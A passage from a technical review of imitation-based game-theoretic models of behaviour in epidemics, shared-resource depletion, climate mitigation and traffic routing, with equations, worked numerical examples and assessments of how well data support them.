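where C_F is the cost of the covering. The left side is the reduction in the chance of infection. It is zero when nobody is infected, rises with prevalence and then falls again, because at very high prevalence the wearer will probably catch the disease anyway. Masks are therefore worthwhile only between two levels of prevalence. With β = 10, β_F = 4, an infection costing 10, a mask costing 1 and distancing costing 2, doing nothing is best below 1.9%, a mask between 1.9% and 2.6%, and distancing above that. A mask would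 stop being better than nothing only at 57%. In their simulations, populations that had settled on masks did not go back to distancing.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay*, found that the upper limit can cause a sudden collapse. In their model recovered people are immediately susceptible again, and a measure reduces transmission to its user by a fraction e:

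dI/dt = β(1 - ex)I(1 - I) - γI

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x){C_I[exp(-(1 - e)gβI) - exp(-gβI)] - C + 2η(2x - 1)}

C is the cost of the measure, g is above 1 if people overestimate how contagious the disease is, and η is the strength of social influence. Suppose the measure halves transmission, an infection costs six times as much as the measure, and η is negligible. Solving their threshold equations then gives these outcomes:

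| R0 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Nobody complies |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Some people comply |
| 2.5 to 4.1 | Everybody complies |
| 4.1 to 5.1 | Everybody or nobody, depending on the start |
| Above 5.1 | Nobody complies |

When compliance collapses at an R0 of 5.1, prevalence jumps from 61% to 80%. Each person gains by giving up the measure, although everyone would be better protected if they all kept using it. Exaggerating the danger can cause the collapse. At an R0 of 2.3, people in a population that does not comply have no reason to start if they overestimate the infection rate by a factor of 2.4 or more.

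This result is a weak basis for advice on public messaging, since the collapse happens only when more than half the population is infected at once, and neither flu nor COVID-19 comes close to that. The result also requires people to weigh their risk over a period long enough for infection to seem almost certain.

### Voluntary measures in the long run

When immunity fades, a disease can stay in a population for good, and people have to decide about precautions indefinitely. Saad-Roy and Traulsen (2023), in *Dynamics in a behavioral–epidemiological model for individual adherence to a nonpharmaceutical intervention*, gave recovered people a rate δ of losing their immunity. A precaution cuts transmission by a fraction e if either of two people uses it, and by more if both do. Someone who takes no precautions faces an infection rate of

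Λ = βI(1 - ex)

and an adherer faces (1 - e)Λ but pays c. If ξ is the perceived cost of an infection, adherence spreads when eξΛ is greater than c. At a state where some adhere and others do not, Λ must therefore equal c/(eξ), whatever the transmission rate. Prevalence is then

I = (μ + δ) / [γ + μ + δ + (γ + μ)(μ + δ)eξ/c]

which does not contain β either. If the disease becomes more contagious, more people take precautions until the risk is back where it was.

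In one example, infections last a week, immunity lasts three months, the precaution halves transmission, and an infection is ten times as bad as a week of precautions. As R0 rises from 3.8 to 7.6, adherence rises from nobody to everybody while prevalence stays at 5.3%. Precautions reduce infections only modestly here. Without them, prevalence would be 6.2% at an R0 of 7.6, because immunity already limits how many people are susceptible.

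Saad-Roy and Traulsen conclude that if a government adds a compulsory measure that reduces transmission, people will relax their voluntary precautions and infections will not fall in the long run, unless those precautions also become less burdensome. Vaccination, by contrast, leaves the risk to each susceptible person unchanged but reduces the number of susceptible people. In the example with an R0 of 6, vaccinating 2% of susceptible people per week lowers prevalence from 5.3% to 4.9%, even though adherence drops from 74% to 65%.

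The model treats adherers and non-adherers as equally likely to be infected at any moment, although the precaution exists to make them differ. Liu, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic*, track susceptible, infected and recovered people separately in each group, which takes six equations. A susceptible adherer catches the disease at the rate

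(1 - e)β[(1 - e)I_A + I_N]

where I_A and I_N are the infected adherers and infected non-adherers as shares of the population. For a susceptible non-adherer the rate is β[(1 - e)I_A + I_N]. People in every state of health switch groups by comparing payoffs.

Adherence takes hold only if e exceeds c/(βξI_N), calculated at the prevalence without adherers. With β = 10 per week, ξ = 5, c = 1 and the same durations as above, the precaution must block at least 31% of transmission. If R0 is below 3.8, nobody adopts even a perfect precaution. Adherence is highest when effectiveness is intermediate, as Saad-Roy and Traulsen also found, because a very effective precaution reduces infections even when few people use it, so the others see no need for it. The starting share of adherers and the speed of switching barely affect the final prevalence. The model unrealistically assumes that recovered people,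 who are temporarily immune, weigh the risk of infection as susceptible people do.

### Social pressure and repeated epidemics

In the models without social pressure, waves of infection usually shrink over time. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that social influence can sustain them. When R0 is 1.8, infection lowers a person's payoff seven times as much as taking precautions does, and people revise their choices quickly, the outcome in their model depends on the strength of social influence, η. Prevalence settles at a steady level when η is below about 0.05 and cycles indefinitely when η is between about 0.05 and 0.27, with longer cycles at higher η. Above that range, the population ends up taking no precautions.

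This happens because people react late. While most people comply, pressure keeps them complying after prevalence has fallen below the indifference level. Once most have stopped, pressure discourages them from starting again until prevalence is well above that level. In the childhood vaccination model of Oraby and colleagues, similar pressure could hold coverage at 100% with no disease. In the social distancing model, compliance without disease is stable only if the pressure outweighs the full payoff loss from the measure.

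Catalano, Paarporn and Gracy (2026), in *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model*, saw the same change in a model with two viruses, such as influenza and a common cold, where nobody carries both at once. Healthy and infected people both decide whether to distance, which reduces their contacts by a fraction e. Let y_1 and y_2 be the shares infected with each virus, s the healthy share, x the share of healthy people who distance and z_i the share of those infected with virus i who do. Then

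dy_i/dt = y_i[β_i s(1 - ex)(1 - ez_i) - δ_i]

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[2(r_1y_1 + r_2y_2) - c]

dz_i/dt = z_i(1 - z_i)(c_i - c)

For virus i, δ_i is the recovery rate, r_i the perceived danger and c_i the social cost of going out while infected. The cost of distancing is c. If only virus 1 circulates, healthy people are indifferent between distancing and not distancing when y_1 = c/(2r_1). The 2 appears because the perceived risk counts both as a gain for distancing and as a loss for not distancing. In one simulation, a quarter of the population stays infected and 12% of healthy people distance.

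If c_i exceeds c for both viruses, all infected people end up distancing. The two viruses can then coexist permanently only if their basic reproduction numbers are exactly equal, which will almost never happen. Otherwise the less contagious virus dies out, no matter how dangerous people believe each one to be. Those beliefs still affect how common the surviving virus is.

Catalano and colleagues then made it more attractive not to distance when few others are distancing. In simulations, infections and distancing could cycle indefinitely, although some starting points still led to a steady state. Only simulations show these cycles, whereas Liu, Zheng and colleagues also identify the mathematical transition that creates the cycles in their model.

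### Reacting to new cases

All these models have people react to the number currently infected. de Meijere and Martin (2025), in *Incentives for self-isolation based on incidence rather than prevalence*, let them also react to incidence, the number of new infections. The choice in their model is whether to isolate when infected, and the share x who would do so follows

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)[pI + (1 - p)J - c/(1 + q)]

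J is the number of new infections per average infectious period, p is the weight on prevalence, and c is the cost of isolating for that whole period. Isolation lasts a fraction 1/(1 + q) of the period. At a steady state, new infections equal recoveries, so J equals the prevalence I and p drops out. If some people isolate and others refuse at that state, prevalence is c/(1 + q), whether people respond to prevalence or to new infections.

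The path to that state does depend on p. New infections rise before the number of infected people does, so a population that follows new infections reacts sooner and has a lower first peak. The benefit is usually small, and it is largest when the disease is very contagious and opinions change fast. The benefit also appeared in simulations on contact data from more than 700 students in Copenhagen, in which the disease spread along Bluetooth contacts and opinions along Facebook friendships.

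In the model, asking infected people to isolate for less than their whole infectious period can lower prevalence, because more of them comply. With an R0 of 5, c = 0.6 and typical delays, two-thirds comply when asked to isolate for the whole period, and prevalence settles at 60%. When they are asked to isolate for about 72% of the period, everybody complies and prevalence falls to 43%. Shortening isolation further lets too many people out while they are still infectious. The prevalences in this example are far too high for a real respiratory disease, but the trade-off between length and compliance does not depend on them.

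An infected person gains nothing for their own health by isolating, so the model has to include some feeling of responsibility for others. Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues (2026), in *The theory of epidemics with altruism*, calculated how much altruism would make it rational to protect others. They found that it can be rational even for someone who values their own life as much as 100,000 other lives.

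### People who look ahead

People who imitate others respond to the current situation, but another family of models has people plan for the whole epidemic. *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic* (Reluga, 2010) treats distancing as a differential game in which each person chooses a level of effort for every moment to minimise their total cost, given what everyone else will do. Reluga calculated how the cost of the epidemic depends on the time until mass vaccination. Glaubitz and Fu point out that distancing in his results approaches a steady level without oscillating.

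*Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) solves a simpler case exactly. In its model, infection is permanent, everybody knows how many people are infected and whether they themselves are, and a vaccine will end the epidemic on a known date. Distancing completely for one unit of time is 1/m times as bad as being infected. The only equilibrium is to go out as usual at first and then distance completely until the vaccine arrives, though for some parameter values only one of these phases occurs.

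In one example, m is 6, 2% of people are infected at the start, and the vaccine arrives after 6 units of time. People go out for the first 3.13 units and distance for the last 2.87, starting when 32% are infected. A copier who compared current costs would prefer distancing once prevalence passed 1/6 (17%). People who look ahead wait longer because staying healthy commits them to distancing until the vaccine comes, which costs 2.87/6 = 0.48 of an infection. Becoming infected therefore makes them worse off by only 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, and dividing 1/6 by 0.52 gives the 32% threshold. The expected cost per person is 0.64 of an infection, compared with 0.89 if nobody distances.

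Surprisingly, this equilibrium is also the best outcome for the population, so free riding does no harm. Someone who delays distancing slightly may become infected but will infect almost nobody, because everyone else is about to distance completely. The result would probably not hold if distancing gave only partial protection, because each new infection would still endanger others.

The two approaches differ most in what people must know. A copier must know the current prevalence and the costs of two options, while a planner must know when the vaccine will arrive and how the epidemic will develop, which depends on everybody else's plans. News that a vaccine will arrive in three months should change a planner's behaviour at once but leaves a copier's unchanged.

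Imitation models and forward-looking models sometimes predict similar behaviour. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, derived an exact formula for the equilibrium of a forward-looking model. In that equilibrium, the strength of distancing at every moment is proportional to the perceived cost of infection and to current prevalence. Someone who only reacts to prevalence could therefore behave much like someone who plans ahead. Olson and Reluga object that the costs in that model are mathematically convenient but debatable. The shape of the cost function matters a great deal, because with one function people reduce their contacts gradually, and with another they switch abruptly from no distancing to complete distancing.

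### What COVID-19 data can show

The imitation models in this section use equations and simulations with illustrative values and are not fitted to COVID-19 cases. Glaubitz and Fu cite the repeated waves of 1918 and 2020 as examples of the pattern they describe. But lockdowns, new variants and the weather also cause waves, so the waves alone are weak evidence of copying. *Endogenous social distancing and its underappreciated impact on the epidemic curve* fits a game-theoretic model of voluntary distancing to data from influenza waves. Its results suggest that voluntary distancing could keep peaks and case numbers about as low as partly immobilising the population would, with a shorter epidemic.

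A good fit to case counts alone would not show that a model describes behaviour correctly. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, note that models that represent behaviour by varying the transmission rate reproduce epidemics very well, but cannot separate changes in behaviour from lockdowns, masks or changes in the virus. Data on behaviour itself would help, and opinion surveys are a poor substitute. When Proverbio and colleagues analysed questionnaires from Italian regions during the pandemic, people's awareness, beliefs and trust explained their protective behaviour poorly.

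The indifference prevalence allows a sharper test. If people copy one another's distancing based on current risk, voluntary distancing should start to decline when infections fall below that level and start to grow when they rise above it. A delay in noticing cases would shift both turning points, while social pressure would move the first to a lower prevalence and the second to a higher one. The test requires frequent measurements of both prevalence and behaviour during a period when the rules didn't change, and such measurements were rare in 2020 and 2021.

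## Shared resources, climate policy and traffic

An epidemic grows when people stop taking precautions, which gives them a reason to start again. Choices about fishing, emissions and driving also affect their own payoffs, because fishing depletes the stock, emissions warm the climate, and drivers slow one another down. Models of all three combine the replicator equation for two strategies with a second equation or a formula for the conditions that the payoffs depend on.

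### A resource that people restore and run down

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the "tragedy of the commons": people who share a pasture overgraze it, because each gains from keeping another animal while all bear the damage. A Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed payoffs models the temptation to overgraze but leaves out the condition of the pasture. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) makes the payoffs depend on a resource level n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full).

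Let x be the share of cooperators, who use the resource with restraint. When the resource is full, the payoffs are those of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1), and defecting always pays more. When it is depleted, cooperators and defectors swap payoffs, so cooperating always pays more. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two cases. This gives

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)(1 + x)(1 - 2n)

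dn/dt = n(1 - n)(θx - (1 - x))

where κ is the imitation rate and θ is how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors degrade it. With θ = 2, the resource grows whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

When the resource is nearly full and most people cooperate, defectors earn more, so people copy them. The resource declines once fewer than a third cooperate. When the resource level n falls below one half, cooperators earn more, but they are rare by then and spread slowly at first, so the resource keeps shrinking for a while before it recovers. The system circles the rest point at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2 forever, and the size of the loop depends only on where it started, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors when a win and a loss are equally large. Small loops take about 9.4 units of time with κ = 1 and 3.0 with κ = 10.

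The loops neither grow nor shrink because the payoffs in the full and depleted states mirror each other. For other payoffs, four numbers decide the outcome. In a depleted resource, let C_0 be the advantage of cooperating when everyone else cooperates, and D_0 the advantage when everyone else defects. In a full resource, let C_1 and D_1 be the advantage of defecting in the same two situations. If all four are positive, the population cycles with growing swings when

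C_0 D_1 > C_1 D_0

and otherwise spirals in to a steady state, except when the two sides are equal. The left side contains the rates at which a rare strategy dwindles while conditions favour the majority. The right side contains the rates at which it recovers once conditions favour it. Neither κ nor θ appears, so faster copying changes the length of the cycles but cannot stop them.

| | C_0 | D_0 | C_1 | D_1 | C_0 D_1 | C_1 D_0 | Outcome |
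|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | Growing cycles |
| Second example | 1.5 | 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.85 | Steady state |

Both examples come from Weitz and colleagues. In the first, each round eventually takes three times as long as the one before (0.375/0.125), and the resource stays close to empty for longer each time. In the second, with θ = 2, a third of the population cooperates and the resource settles at about 40% of its full level. The temptation to overuse a full resource is six times as strong in the second example, which helps to stabilise the system because defectors return before the resource has filled up.

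If cooperating does not always pay more in a depleted resource, the cycles disappear, but often because the resource never recovers:

| When the resource is depleted | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Defecting always pays more | Depletion |
| Cooperating pays more only if enough others cooperate | Depletion |
| Cooperating pays more only if few others cooperate | Depletion with some cooperators left, or partial recovery |
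| Cooperating always pays more | Partial recovery, or cycles |

A shared resource can avoid permanent depletion only if cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting, even for someone surrounded by defectors. This suggests subsidising the first people to fish less in a depleted fishery, who would otherwise give up catch while everyone else keeps overfishing.

The model lets a resource recover from any level above zero, although a real fish population that has shrunk to a few individuals may die out. It also leaves out natural regrowth, so the resource recovers only through the efforts of cooperators. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) also covers resources that grow or decay on their own or have tipping points. In this more general framework, the outcome can depend on how fast people adjust relative to the environment.

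*General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) shows that the copying rule matters too. With C_0 = 3, D_1 = 0.2 and C_1 = D_0 = 0.7, the condition for cycling holds (C_0D_1 = 0.6 exceeds C_1D_0 = 0.49), and under the replicator equation the swings grow indefinitely. Under the Fermi rule with K = 4, a payoff advantage of 3 makes copying only slightly more likely than an advantage of 0.7 does, so a rare strategy recovers relatively faster. The swings then settle at a fixed size, and the resource never comes arbitrarily close to empty.

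Weitz and colleagues chose the payoffs, θ and the speeds for illustration. They did not measure these quantities or n, which has no physical unit, and they did not test the equations on a real fishery or pasture.

Public goods games, in which players decide how much to give to a common pot that benefits everyone, offer a closer link to data. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) fits a Fermi copying rule to such games in 134 Honduran villages, simulating groups of five over ten rounds. The fit adjusts two numbers, how strongly people copy and how large an advantage or disadvantage high contributors have. The best fit gives high contributors a slight disadvantage. It reproduces the overall decline in contributions and how often high contributors stay high, but it underestimates how often low contributors stay low. This mismatch matters because the model has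 as many adjustable numbers as there are independent numbers to match, which are the chances that a high contributor stays high and that a low one stays low. People may differ in ways that a single copying rule leaves out. The games also had no resource that could run down, so they test the copying part of the model but not the feedback between behavior and the resource.

### Climate policy

For the climate, the feedback is much slower. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, divide the world's population into mitigators, a share x, and non-mitigators. Mitigators bear costs such as buying solar panels or a hybrid car. Mitigation spreads by pairwise proportional imitation at the rate κ:

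dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)(-c + f(T_f) + d(2x - 1))

This has the same form as the vaccination equation with social pressure, with warming in place of prevalence. The net cost of mitigation, c, is the cost of mitigating minus any cost of not doing so, such as a carbon tax. The strength of social norms is d, and the function f turns warming into a reason to mitigate:

f(T) = f_max/(1 + exp(-a(T - T_c)))

It rises with T_f, the warming people expect, in an S-shape from near zero to f_max. The rise is steepest when T_f equals the critical temperature T_c, and the parameter a sets how steep it is. People estimate T_f by extending the trend of the past ten years. If warming rose from 1.0 to 1.2°C in that time and people look 25 years ahead, T_f is 1.7°C.

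The second half is a simple climate model in which emissions are proportional to 1 - x. Plants, soils and oceans absorb part of the carbon, and the rest builds up in the atmosphere and raises the temperature. Bury and colleagues hold behaviour fixed up to 2014 and then start the copying equation with 5% mitigators.

At first, norms hold mitigation back. With c = 1 and d = 1, the middle of the ranges considered, mitigation would spread without norms once f exceeded 1, but with norms and 5% mitigators, f must exceed 1.9. In the simulations, strong norms delay the spread for decades and hardly speed it up later, because by then the high temperature dominates the decision.

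Copying speed then determines how long the change takes. If the bracket stayed at 2, mitigators would need 74 years to grow from 5% to 50% with κ = 0.02 per year, the lowest value Bury and colleagues allowed, and a little over 7 years with κ = 0.2, the highest. Peak warming ranges from 2.2°C with very fast copying to 3.5°C with copying on the timescale of a generation, and they consider the slower copying more realistic. If behaviour never changes, temperatures keep rising.

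Cutting the cost of mitigation by 67% raises the share of mitigators in 2060 from 10% to 90%. If people look ten years further ahead, peak warming falls by 0.6°C, and if they look ten years less far ahead, it rises by 1°C. A slightly dimmer sun raises peak warming, because slower warming gives people less reason to act while emissions continue.

Bury and colleagues conclude that the most efficient policy first speeds up social learning, for instance through media coverage, and then lowers costs. This works only once mitigation already looks attractive, because κ speeds up change in either direction. While the bracket is negative, faster copying makes the share of mitigators fall faster. With a bracket of -1 for ten years, a 5% share would shrink to 4.1% at κ = 0.02 but to 0.7% at κ = 0.2.

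A larger problem is that the payoffs leave out the tragedy of the commons. One person's solar panels don't noticeably change the temperature, so warming harms that person equally whether they mitigate or not, and a purely self-interested person would ignore it when comparing the two options. Bury and colleagues instead count expected warming as a cost to non-mitigators and a benefit to mitigators. The function f is therefore best understood as concern about the climate, which the model assumes outweighs the incentive to free ride once warming is high enough.

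The climate parameters come from an earlier model fitted to historical temperature and carbon data. Bury and colleagues call the social parameters more speculative and give them wide ranges. The copying equation starts only in 2014, so the historical fit does not test whether it describes people correctly. The figures of 2.2 and 3.5°C show how sensitive warming is to behaviour under these assumptions, and are not forecasts.

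Several later versions keep the same core. *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) adds a burst of extra carbon, for example from forest fires, that begins near 2 or 3°C of warming. Fast enough copying can prevent the burst, while costs and norms have little effect on it. With very strong norms, however, the burst can trigger mitigation. For c = 1 and d = 3, a population of non-mitigators changes only when f exceeds 4, and a sudden jump in temperature can push f above 4. This version uses the social parameters of the 2019 model, so it is no better grounded in data on behaviour.

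In *When Simple is Enough* (2025), the same three researchers tested another simplification, the division into two groups, by replacing the groups with 100 degrees of support for mitigation. Temperature and average mitigation usually stayed within 15% of their values in the two-group version. This supports the simplification, but only by comparing one model with another. Other versions add climate-denying rumours. *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025) adds differences in wealth and a tendency to associate with similar people.

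*Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (2025) goes furthest towards measurement, with a model of five world regions that draws on geophysical, economic and social survey data. In the model, support for mitigation develops very differently across regions, and social learning and norms can amplify a region's existing attitudes. Surveys can measure how many people support mitigation and how they see its costs. Estimating κ is harder because it requires repeated observations of the same people and information about whom they learned from.

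### Traffic

On the roads, payoffs respond within minutes, so the model needs no second equation. A direct road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everybody uses it, or 20 + 80x minutes when a share x does. A ring road always takes 60 minutes. Drivers use pairwise proportional imitation, with the differences in travel time divided by 80. Then

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(60 - 20 - 80x)/80 = x(1 - x)(½ - x)

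which is the Hawk-Dove equation at half the speed. The numbers are invented for this example.

This is a congestion game, and so has a potential function that copying raises. Sandholm gives the general formula: for each road, add up the delays that drivers would face if they joined it one after another, then take the negative of the total. In the example this gives

f = -60 + 40x - 40x²

whose slope, 40 - 80x, is the time saved by switching to the direct road.

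| Time | Share on the direct road | Direct road (minutes) | Ring road (minutes) | Average (minutes) | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 36.0 | 60 | 55.2 | -53.6 |
| 2 | 29.3% | 43.4 | 60 | 55.1 | -51.7 |
| 6 | 41.7% | 53.4 | 60 | 57.2 | -50.3 |
| 10 | 46.9% | 57.5 | 60 | 58.8 | -50.0 |
| 20 | 49.7% | 59.8 | 60 | 59.9 | -50.0 |

The potential rises until both roads take 60 minutes. This state is the game's Nash equilibrium. Traffic researchers call it a Wardrop equilibrium, which means that all routes in use take the same time and no unused route is faster.

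Average travel time would fall to 55 minutes if only 25% of drivers took the direct road, with trips of 40 minutes on that road and 60 minutes for everyone else. Copying moves the share past 25% because each driver who switches to the direct road saves time but slows down everyone already on it. The potential includes only the delay that each newcomer faces, not the delay they cause to others.

A toll can correct this. Sandholm describes charging each user of a strategy for the harm they do to everyone else, which on the direct road equals 80x minutes. Travel time plus toll on the direct road is then 20 + 160x minutes, which equals 60 at x = 25%. With the toll, the potential becomes the average payoff before tolls, so drivers who copy one another now reduce the average travel time.

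Without a toll, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum if delays rise linearly with traffic, a result Sandholm attributes to Roughgarden and Tardos. In the example, the ratio is 60/55, or about 1.09. If the direct road took 60x minutes instead, everybody would use it and need 60 minutes, while an even split would average 45 minutes, so the ratio would be exactly 4/3.

These conclusions extend to whole road networks. *Balancing Traffic in Networks* (2009) proves that almost every path of the replicator equation converges to a single Wardrop equilibrium, even when a network has many. In *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Ackermann and Hoefer (2008) study a finite number of drivers who all reconsider their routes at the same time and copy another driver only if they expect to save enough time. The drivers quickly reach a state in which only a small fraction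 have travel times far from the average, and the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of drivers. If everyone started on the ring road, though, there would be nobody on the direct road to copy, so it would stay empty even though it would save them 40 minutes. Drivers could find the direct road on a map, so pure copying is less plausible for them than for parents or fishermen.

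Laboratory evidence supports the equilibrium more than the idea that drivers reach it by copying each other. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) mainly studies AI agents, but it also includes an experiment in which 240 people, in twelve groups of 20, chose between two roads. Each road took 20 + 80x minutes, where x is the share of the group using it, so an even split was both the equilibrium and the best outcome. The groups stayed close to it. However, they would also have stayed near an even split if each person had tossed a coin, with an average travel time of 62 minutes instead of 60. Participants also received public information, either the previous travel times on both roads or a tip naming the less crowded one with a warning that others might follow it, so they did not need to look at another driver's result.

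Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, estimated drivers' behaviour from laboratory experiments and from vehicle trajectories recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In their model, commuters don't copy. They update an estimate of each route's travel cost every day,

new estimate = (1 - η) × old estimate + η × latest cost

and choose cheaper routes with higher probability. The data determine the learning rate η and how sharply people respond to cost differences. Wu and colleagues found meaningful learning from day to day among the Ann Arbor commuters, along with large changes in how many people travelled. In the laboratory, learning between days was not enough to explain choices once people received information during the trip.

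Traffic is the best measured of the three cases because trajectory data show which routes people take and how long their trips last. Wu and colleagues still say that estimating behaviour from such data is underexplored, and their result does not establish whether drivers copy each other. The model assumes commuters know the latest cost of every route, including those they did not drive, but does not specify how they learn it. They could get it from an app, the radio or a colleague who arrived earlier, and only the last would be imitation.
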